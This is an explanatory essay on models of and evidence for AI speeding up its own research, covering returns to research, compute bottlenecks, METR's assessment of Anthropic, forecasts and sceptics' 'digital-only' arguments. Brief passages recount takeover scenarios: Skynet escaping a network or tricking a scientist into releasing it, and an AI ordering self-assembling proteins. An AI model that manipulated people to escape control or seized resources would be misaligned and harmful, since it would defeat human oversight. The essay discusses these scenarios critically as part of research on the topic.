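If improvement comes in steps, growth is therefore faster than exponential, but without a singularity, whenever the gains grow fast enough and generations can't shrink towards zero. In the earlier picture, this looked like an unlikely special case.

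### What would keep generations from shrinking

The loops that could improve AI take very different amounts of time. Ord estimates that replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and rewriting the software tools around a finished model can take seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if the model itself stayed the same.

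Training runs of three months or more are the most obvious lower limit. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that training runs need not stay that long. A company that doubles the efficiency of training can make a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's rough central estimate is that after full automation, software would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled. If one more doubling goes into halving the length of training, the number rises to six. In the first equation, this lowers p from 1.2 to about 1.17, and the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

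In that calculation, companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, with a first training run of 100 days and software progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In a typical case, retraining increased the time to infinity from 5 months to 16. With a first run of 30 days, the time was 10 months. Forethought concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs had become much shorter beforehand or companies found large gains that didn't require retraining.

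Both calculations reach infinity only because they set no minimum length for a useful training run. They also require companies to spread the work over enough chips at once. But so far training runs have become longer. The research organisation Epoch AI found that from 2020 the time developers spent training frontier language models grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, because longer ones would not make economic sense. Companies chose longer runs to get more capable models, so the trend does not show that they couldn't shorten them. Still, nobody has yet seen generation time shrink as a singularity would require.

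More researchers would not necessarily help, because some steps have to follow others. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Jones's equation has no such limit. With λ fixed at 0.6, multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand always makes research about 63 times as fast, whether the team starts with ten or ten billion.

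Trammell argues that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on tools for dividing up and recombining their work, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If they improve more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Because AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, Trammell expects a large one-time jump from switching to them, after which the limit on how many can usefully work at once could return.

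### When one improvement leads to more than one

Even without a singularity, a company would want to know whether its improvements were building on themselves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies this much as an epidemiologist studies an outbreak. Suppose a laboratory gets a small unexpected improvement. The self-improvement loop is amplifying that improvement if the lead it provides grows with each development cycle, and damping it if the lead shrinks.

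Burtsev's reproduction number is the extra research productivity an improvement brings, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing and training to reach the next system, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Amplification requires a number above 1. Under Jones's equation, the number equals the ratio r if the whole gain survives. But if r is 1.2 and a fifth of the gain is lost, perhaps because people can't review the machines' work fast enough, the number is 0.96 and improvements die out. Better review could therefore start an explosion even if the AI itself became no more capable.

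The reproduction number doesn't depend on how fast progress already is. A company that doubles its spending finds improvements faster but also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the balance stays the same. Progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold can look like ordinary growth for a while. The length of the cycle limits the speed of amplification. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a lead can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers the company adds.

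Burtsev's most distinctive result is that laboratories that learn from one another can amplify improvements together even when none could do so alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 by themselves, and an improvement at one also produces 0.4 of an improvement at the other. If both improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's in the next cycle, or 1.1 in total. This effect might not show up in an estimate based on one company's internal data.

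### How the fast phase would end

Ord expects a real explosion to pass through several phases. It starts with the exponential growth that human researchers produce. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase with faster-than-exponential growth. When generations cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a new and much steeper exponential. If each generation doubles A, and the generation time has fallen from a year to three months, A goes from doubling every year to growing sixteenfold. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

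That final level might be far below any limit on intelligence. Even the best possible silicon chips or neural networks may fall well short of what other designs could do, and a system may lack training data for some skills. Ord points out that people who discuss intelligence explosions often assume these explosions end in near-perfect rationality, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect that.

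The fast phase might also end because AI improves some parts of the process and not others. If training a model involves two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI finds ever better methods for only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. Progress can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a time and then stall, unless AI begins to improve the other half too. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Some methods can also yield only limited gains. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

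Burtsev adds that a breakthrough could restart the process by opening a new supply of easy improvements, so there might be several explosions separated by slower periods. Even growth that follows an ordinary curve could be hard for people to handle. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

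In most of these models, A measures how much research labour a given amount of compute can supply. Ord therefore thinks the models describe a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats them as something of a lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that was more productive.

But the models may also make an explosion look too likely, because they assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this assumption by dividing research into tasks and separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to rise fast enough, and the slower of the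 two limits its pace.

If only efficiency improves, more and more AI researchers wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, and total research labour stops growing. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, research capacity has to rise more than 1.78-fold for each doubling of the technology, so the output of the automated workforce has to grow by at least that much. If no task can substitute for another, the share of work that only people can do also has to shrink as fast, for example from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. AI never has to take over the last task, as long as the human share keeps falling quickly enough.

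Tadepalli's model still assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable, though only within a single task. It also covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it cannot show whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training would stop an explosion.

The choice of measure matters even for a singularity. Taking the logarithm of A makes no difference, because A and log A reach infinity on the same date, but other changes of scale do matter. Ord considers a system whose average time between mistakes goes to infinity. This only means that its success rate has reached 100 per cent, which is useful but not mysterious. He applies the same warning to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress based on how long a task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kind of task in the test, but it could still be worse than people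 at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas. Unlimited efficiency would not guarantee ability in every field either, since more computing may not help much where nobody can easily check the answers.

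## Evidence on whether AI research is speeding itself up

Nobody has yet fully automated AI research, so the evidence on whether automated research would speed itself up is indirect. It comes from the years when people did nearly all the work, or from the partial automation of the last two years.

### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues relied on estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of research effort with the improvement of software in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, and measured software by how little computation it needs to reach a given performance. If research effort doubles while software efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

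Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but with wide uncertainty. The estimate for language models was 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21, the only interval wholly above 1. The estimate for computer vision was 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and the interval for reinforcement learning ran from 0.38 to 2.71. An earlier study by Erdil and colleagues, summarised in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), found 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best. Its estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

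Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. Data on output are also limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Across the three subfields, the exponent on research effort (λ) averages 1.40, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β) averages 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^−(1.40 − 1.01), or about 76 per cent, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

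The calculation ignores any bottleneck in compute or data, and the formula reaches infinity only two months after the tenfold speedup. The average λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas researchers are usually assumed to partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any sudden jump when millions of automated researchers begin work.

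### Whether researchers can replace compute

All of these estimates come from years when AI companies were buying far more chips, which would not be true of a software-driven explosion.

Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this with figures from OpenAI. After late 2022 the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold, which puts r just under 1. But this estimate holds only if compute grows along with the number of researchers. If compute stays fixed and the number of researchers doubles, research effort rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 per cent. For the fixed-compute case, Ho and Whitfill therefore divided all their estimates by three, which lowers r to 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision, values at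 which progress would fade.

That correction assumes a particular formula for how researchers and compute combine. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find the right formula from what companies bought. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Even an unlimited number of researchers can speed progress up only so far if it is below 1.

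Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. They were therefore treating computation and researchers as substitutes, and Whitfill and Wu accordingly estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the test, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation. A researcher may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and those models kept growing. The new estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

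A made-up case shows why the answers are opposite. Suppose researchers' pay stays the same, the price of computation halves, and frontier training runs use eight times as much computation. A frontier-sized experiment then costs four times as much as before. If companies also spend a larger share of their budget on computation, they are either buying more of it because it got cheaper or paying more for large experiments they can't do without. The same spending fits both explanations, and which one is right depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model.

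The data are too weak to settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was constant, an error in it would not matter, but if it changed over time, it could invalidate the estimate for frontier experiments. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity of 2.58 fell below 1, to 0.89.

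Even a bottleneck that prevents runaway growth might leave room for a large speedup. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines an elasticity of about 0.83, slightly below 1. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, so a year of progress at the old pace would take about twelve days.

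The benefit of a new algorithm may also depend on the size of the training run that uses it. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Over three years, that is a gain of nearly 16-fold at frontier scale and 3.4-fold at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If most progress has been of this kind, a company that stopped adding chips would soon get less from its new algorithms, and past estimates of r are higher than the value that would apply in a software-only explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large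 scale because they expected to scale up, and would look for different ones if their stock of chips were fixed.

Progress in algorithms is itself difficult to measure. Companies may use more compute on a model when they know its design is good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this would bias the standard estimates, because outsiders see the compute but not all of the design improvements.

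AI researchers give compute more weight than labour. Respondents to the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed the previous decade's progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. So many people answered 0 or 100 per cent that some had probably misunderstood the question. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover, though only a few companies could afford to do this at frontier scale.

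### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues asked more directly how much extra research each improvement in AI makes possible. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

Acceleration sustains itself in their model if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

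(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They set the last number at 6.5, based on how index scores rise with compute across many models, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

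At that threshold, each gain leads to another of the same size. One index point raises research effort by 15 per cent, the extra effort makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, and the extra efficiency adds about one more index point (6.5 × 0.15).

The available evidence gives only a rough estimate of the actual value. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the system card published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 per cent a point. At that rate, each point gained would lead to only about 0.56 of another. To reach the threshold, the 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

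The true figure is probably below 9 per cent, because a fourfold uplift is hard to believe. That estimate comes from people's impressions of their own work, and an influential 2025 study found that AI tools had made software engineers slower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its reliance on answers that people find hard to calibrate. In METR's own survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 per cent a point.

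Faster engineering does not speed up research by the same amount. An engineer who spends half her day writing code can at most double her output, however fast AI writes the code. Research also needs compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total by only 59 per cent.

But an average over 16 points does not show whether the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight points had made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last eight had supplied the rest of a fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have raised productivity by 13 per cent, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

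The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. Published figures for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold to tenfold. The same formula gives very different answers across that range, assuming research inputs still triple every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort each index point must add |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at frontier scale) | 18% |
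| 3-fold (the value Cunningham and colleagues used) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 7% |

With the tenfold figure, even 9 per cent would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold, and those inputs have probably been growing faster since companies began running large numbers of coding agents. The calculation is most useful for showing what to measure.

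### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

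These numbers are much better evidence of how widely the company uses AI than of how fast its research moves. Eight times as much code may contain far fewer than eight times as many useful ideas. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent. Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but as Tadepalli notes, it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the 26 per cent figure.

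Many people expect judgement to be the last part of research that machines take over. Anthropic compared AI with its own researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made better choices than the researchers half of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is an advance, but choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research programme.

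OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company short of chips would be unlikely to do that unless the agents were useful. But OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the final share could be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. GPT-6, one of its newer models, still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

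### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from outside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

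METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

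METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The speedup in messier work could be much smaller.

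Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or about every 131 days if the trend is measured from 2023. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

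Self-improvement would shorten the doubling time, but so would faster growth in compute or a better training method found by people. By one estimate, algorithms account for only 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons, and compute accounts for the rest. Most of the tasks involve software, and success on a benchmark does not always save people time at work.

Tadepalli used the time horizon to test the two conditions in his model, that AI must both take over more research tasks and become more efficient at the ones it already does. From the lengths of METR's 96 tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After he removed the part of the trend due to compute, the returns for automation came to 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. The returns for efficiency were 1.07, just above the threshold, because efficiency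 had been growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect what people have published. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, but only AI companies can measure it on their best models.

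### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

None of these measurements shows that AI progress is sustaining its own acceleration. If a new tool made every researcher twice as productive and then never improved, progress would become twice as fast and stay at that speed. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to keep rising even if AI companies hired nobody and bought no more chips. METR compared two periods, which is enough to detect one change of speed but not to tell whether another will follow. Leading AI companies have also been doubling or tripling their staff every year, so nobody has observed whether progress would keep accelerating without more staff and chips.

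Burtsev argues that a steep benchmark curve neither proves nor disproves that AI research is speeding itself up. To find out, researchers would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much each improvement adds to research productivity and how much harder the next one is to find. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report the necessary data, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and automated researchers.

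Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the speed of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. A single lasting jump in productivity could therefore be enough to meet it.

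In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought in early November that Anthropic had passed it.

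Cotra reports that the same week, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company has the best access to the data, but it also has a financial interest in how investors read such a statement, because it is preparing to sell shares.

### Forecasts of acceleration

In August 2025 METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. The question is still open, but METR's 2026 finding of a doubling at Anthropic within about fourteen months makes 8 per cent look low. That finding covers only one company and is based on benchmark scores rather than effective compute.

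In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolated time horizons and expected AI to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. A horizon of 20 hours that doubled every three months, for example, would pass 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, in under a year and a half. People would still have a lot of checking to do if AI succeeded at only 50 per cent of such projects.

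METR's assessment led some commentators to expect events much sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged Anthropic to be several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that many readers had considered extreme. He pointed out that METR had found no clear bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He noted that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement within about a year, and Cotra noted that one put superintelligence within about the same time.

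Those dates assume that the acceleration compounds. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate, compared with fourteen if the pace doubles again each year. After one year, the two paths have only just begun to separate.

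## The view that the change would stay digital

Nearly all the evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from code, mathematics and benchmarks, which is work that people do on computers. Some sceptics accept that this work could speed up enormously and still expect houses, hospitals and roads to stay much as they are. Their digital-only view comes in three versions:

- In the strong version, AI never crosses from screens into physical life.
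- In the moderate version, AI does cross, but only at the speed of construction, medical trials and law.
- In the observer-relative version, whether an intelligence explosion has happened depends on who is watching. Members of a virtual society and people outside it would experience different things.

Writers often argue for the moderate version and then draw the strong version's conclusion. But slow change can still be large. A country that replaced 3 per cent of its buildings every year would replace them all in about 33 years.

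### Software without hands

In the 2010s the blogger Kyle Munkittrick stated the strong version in its simplest form in *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, published by Discover. He was answering the futurist Michael Anissimov, who had warned that an advanced AI might build self-replicating machines or alter the atmosphere. Munkittrick wrote that he doubted such arguments whenever they described the AI doing something, because nobody explained how it would act on anything outside a computer.

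Munkittrick called the singularity "just a digital tempest in a teacup" and used the *Terminator* films to illustrate why. The military AI Skynet can attack humanity only because people first connect it to nuclear weapons and then build it an army of robots. On a closed network it would be trapped. If it escaped and infected every computer, it still could not touch anything, and if it launched the missiles, it would destroy its own power supply. It might trick a scientist into releasing it, but it would then need a factory that could run without people, and everything that supplies that factory.

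This is a reasonable argument against an overnight takeover. It is much weaker as a claim about what AI can ever do, because it rests on a shortage of robots rather than a limit of software. Munkittrick said he would start to worry once the economy ran on robot labour alone. He also granted that a hostile AI might wreck communications networks, which hospitals and food deliveries depend on.

### Bits and atoms

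The essayist Freddie deBoer made a fuller case in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* in 2026. He was replying to the writer Katherine Dee, who believes the singularity has already happened and mentioned that she was typing on an iPhone while looking at 3D renderings of her unborn children. deBoer pointed out that fetal ultrasound dates from the 1950s, and that parents care much more about whether the baby lives. In 1900, about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday. The figure fell to around 30 by 1950 and about 20 by 1970, and it is now a little under 6. Sanitation, antibiotics, pasteurisation and hospital births brought about most of this decline before the digital revolution began.

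Other measures follow the same pattern. American households spent about half their budgets on food in 1870 and about 15 per cent in 1970. The rate at which women died in childbirth fell by 99 per cent between 1900 and 1970. deBoer takes his explanation from the economist Robert Gordon, who argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the great gains in material life came in a single cluster between about 1870 and 1970. These included electricity, indoor plumbing, the internal combustion engine, refrigeration and antibiotics. Gordon adds that a society can make each of these gains only once. For example, once a household has running water and no longer spends hours fetching it every day, later improvements to the tap cannot save those hours again.

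deBoer thinks a person moved from 1926 to 1976 would find the world nearly unrecognisable, while a person moved from 1976 to 2026 would soon feel at home. The planes are no faster and people build houses the same way. He sums up the reason as "bits are easy, atoms are hard". The old gains came from steel, concrete, copper wire, chlorine and penicillin, and "no algorithm has ever laid a water pipe".

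He also argues that language models supply what was already abundant. By 2022 the internet held more text, images and music than anyone could use, and there was no shortage of apps. People were short of cheap energy, housing, public transport and better cancer treatments. He grants that AI has made modest contributions to the study of proteins and the search for drugs, but says nobody has demonstrated how a model that completes code would lead to a cure for pancreatic cancer.

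The infant mortality figures are less one-sided than deBoer suggests. The rate fell by 70 per cent between 1900 and 1950, and it has fallen by about 70 per cent again since 1970. The second fall saved far fewer lives because far fewer babies were dying. The percentage decline has also slowed, with the rate dropping by only about a quarter in the last thirty years. deBoer anticipates the objection that little room is left for improvement and says it proves his point. But a rate already close to zero could not fall far enough to reveal a new revolution. The price of housing or energy would be a better test.

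Some of the old gains also came from new knowledge rather than new physical goods. deBoer ranks routine handwashing above the latest televisions, but people had soap and water long before they knew that washing their hands prevented disease. His point about abundance also applies less well to an AI that does research than to one that writes cover letters, because few people think the world has too many good cancer researchers.

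deBoer says what would change his mind. American growth has stayed at about 2 per cent a year since language models arrived, and AI has not cured a single disease, so either a lasting jump in growth or a cure would count against him. He has also bet that the American economy will stay normal for three years. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* gives some of the terms. Unemployment must be no higher than 18 per cent, and employment in professional and business services must not have fallen by more than 35 per cent from its level in February 2026. Those terms are a poor test of the digital-only view. If AI replaced enough office workers, deBoer would lose even if builders went on building houses exactly as before.

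The strong version, taken literally, is easy to refute, because one well-documented case of AI changing ordinary physical life would be enough. A widely used medicine that people would not otherwise have found would count. deBoer's claim that AI won't bring changes like those of 1870–1970 is more interesting, and refuting it would take a large change in how most people live.

### Experiments that take time

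In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticized a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI seizes the internet's spare computing power within hours. Within a few more hours, it works out how to design artificial proteins and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building advanced nanotechnology. Kelly imagined such an AI appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045, and said "not much" would happen the next day.

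He calls the mistake thinkism, the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. No one can find out how cells age by reading everything biologists have written, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Somebody has to run experiments on living things, which can go no faster than a cell's metabolism. A computer can simulate a cell at high speed, but researchers then have to check the simulation against real cells. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would likewise still need a particle collider.

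Suppose a treatment for ageing requires five experiments on mice, each lasting three years and depending on the result of the one before. If researchers need a year of thought before each experiment, the whole programme takes 20 years. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut that to 15. It might also choose better experiments and need only three, which would take nine years.

Kelly's argument limits the first kind of saving but not the second, and he agrees that a superhuman AI would speed up science. The disagreement is about how many experiments intelligence can replace. Protein research partly supports both sides. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict in minutes a protein shape that might once have taken a laboratory months or years to determine, but DeepMind trained it on structures that experimenters had worked out over about half a century. Kelly's case is therefore strong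 against a transformation within days but much weaker against one within twenty years.

### Weak links

Economists make a more general version of Kelly's point, and call a bottleneck such as a slow experiment a weak link. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a person today has about 100 million times as many transistors on their desk as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

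A hypothetical building project takes 100 weeks. Designers, engineers and accountants spend 30 weeks at their computers, and site work and inspections take the other 70. If AI made the computer work instantaneous and nothing else changed, the project would still take 70 weeks, making it only about 1.43 times as fast (100/70).

| Speed of the digital 30% | Speed of the other 70% | Speed of the whole |
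|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Unchanged | 1.37 times |
| Infinite | Unchanged | 1.43 times |
| Infinite | 2 times | 2.9 times |
| Infinite | 10 times | 14 times |

Once the digital work goes ten times as fast, speeding it up further saves almost no time, while doubling the speed of the site work saves far more.

The example assumes that the steps happen one after another, that all of them are necessary, and that better digital work never shortens the physical work. The last assumption is the most doubtful. A better design might use parts that workers can fit in half the time, or avoid a mistake that would have added ten weeks. The calculation also covers only how long one project takes, not how many can go on at once. A country with enough workers or machines could double the number of houses it builds each year without building any single house faster.

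Some slow steps are also slower than they have to be. A public consultation takes four weeks because lawmakers chose that length, and they could change it. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its full design strength, whatever the law says. The moderate version treats both delays as fixed, an assumption that is better supported for concrete than for consultations.

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links. He expects the weak links to delay the large gains, perhaps by decades. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses the delay, which is only half of his argument. Jones had finished his own article before Anthropic approached him, and he took leave from Stanford University in June 2026 to work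 at Anthropic.

He also warns that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. If every link in a chain is necessary, breaking one can stop the whole chain, so a person who used AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory could do great harm long before AI could build a house. An entirely digital technology could therefore still damage life in the physical world, even if it did little to improve it.

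The delay depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that machines' productivity at a given task in the American economy has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, the ratio of machine to human productivity grows by a factor of about 2.4 in thirty years. Most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines, whose productivity grows faster.

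People can accept the arithmetic of their weak-links model and still expect very different futures. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the model can yield output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, with no detectable explosion in growth until after 2100. In the fastest case, which assumes that every machine improves as computer chips have, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 per cent, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner.

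### How fast the economy could grow

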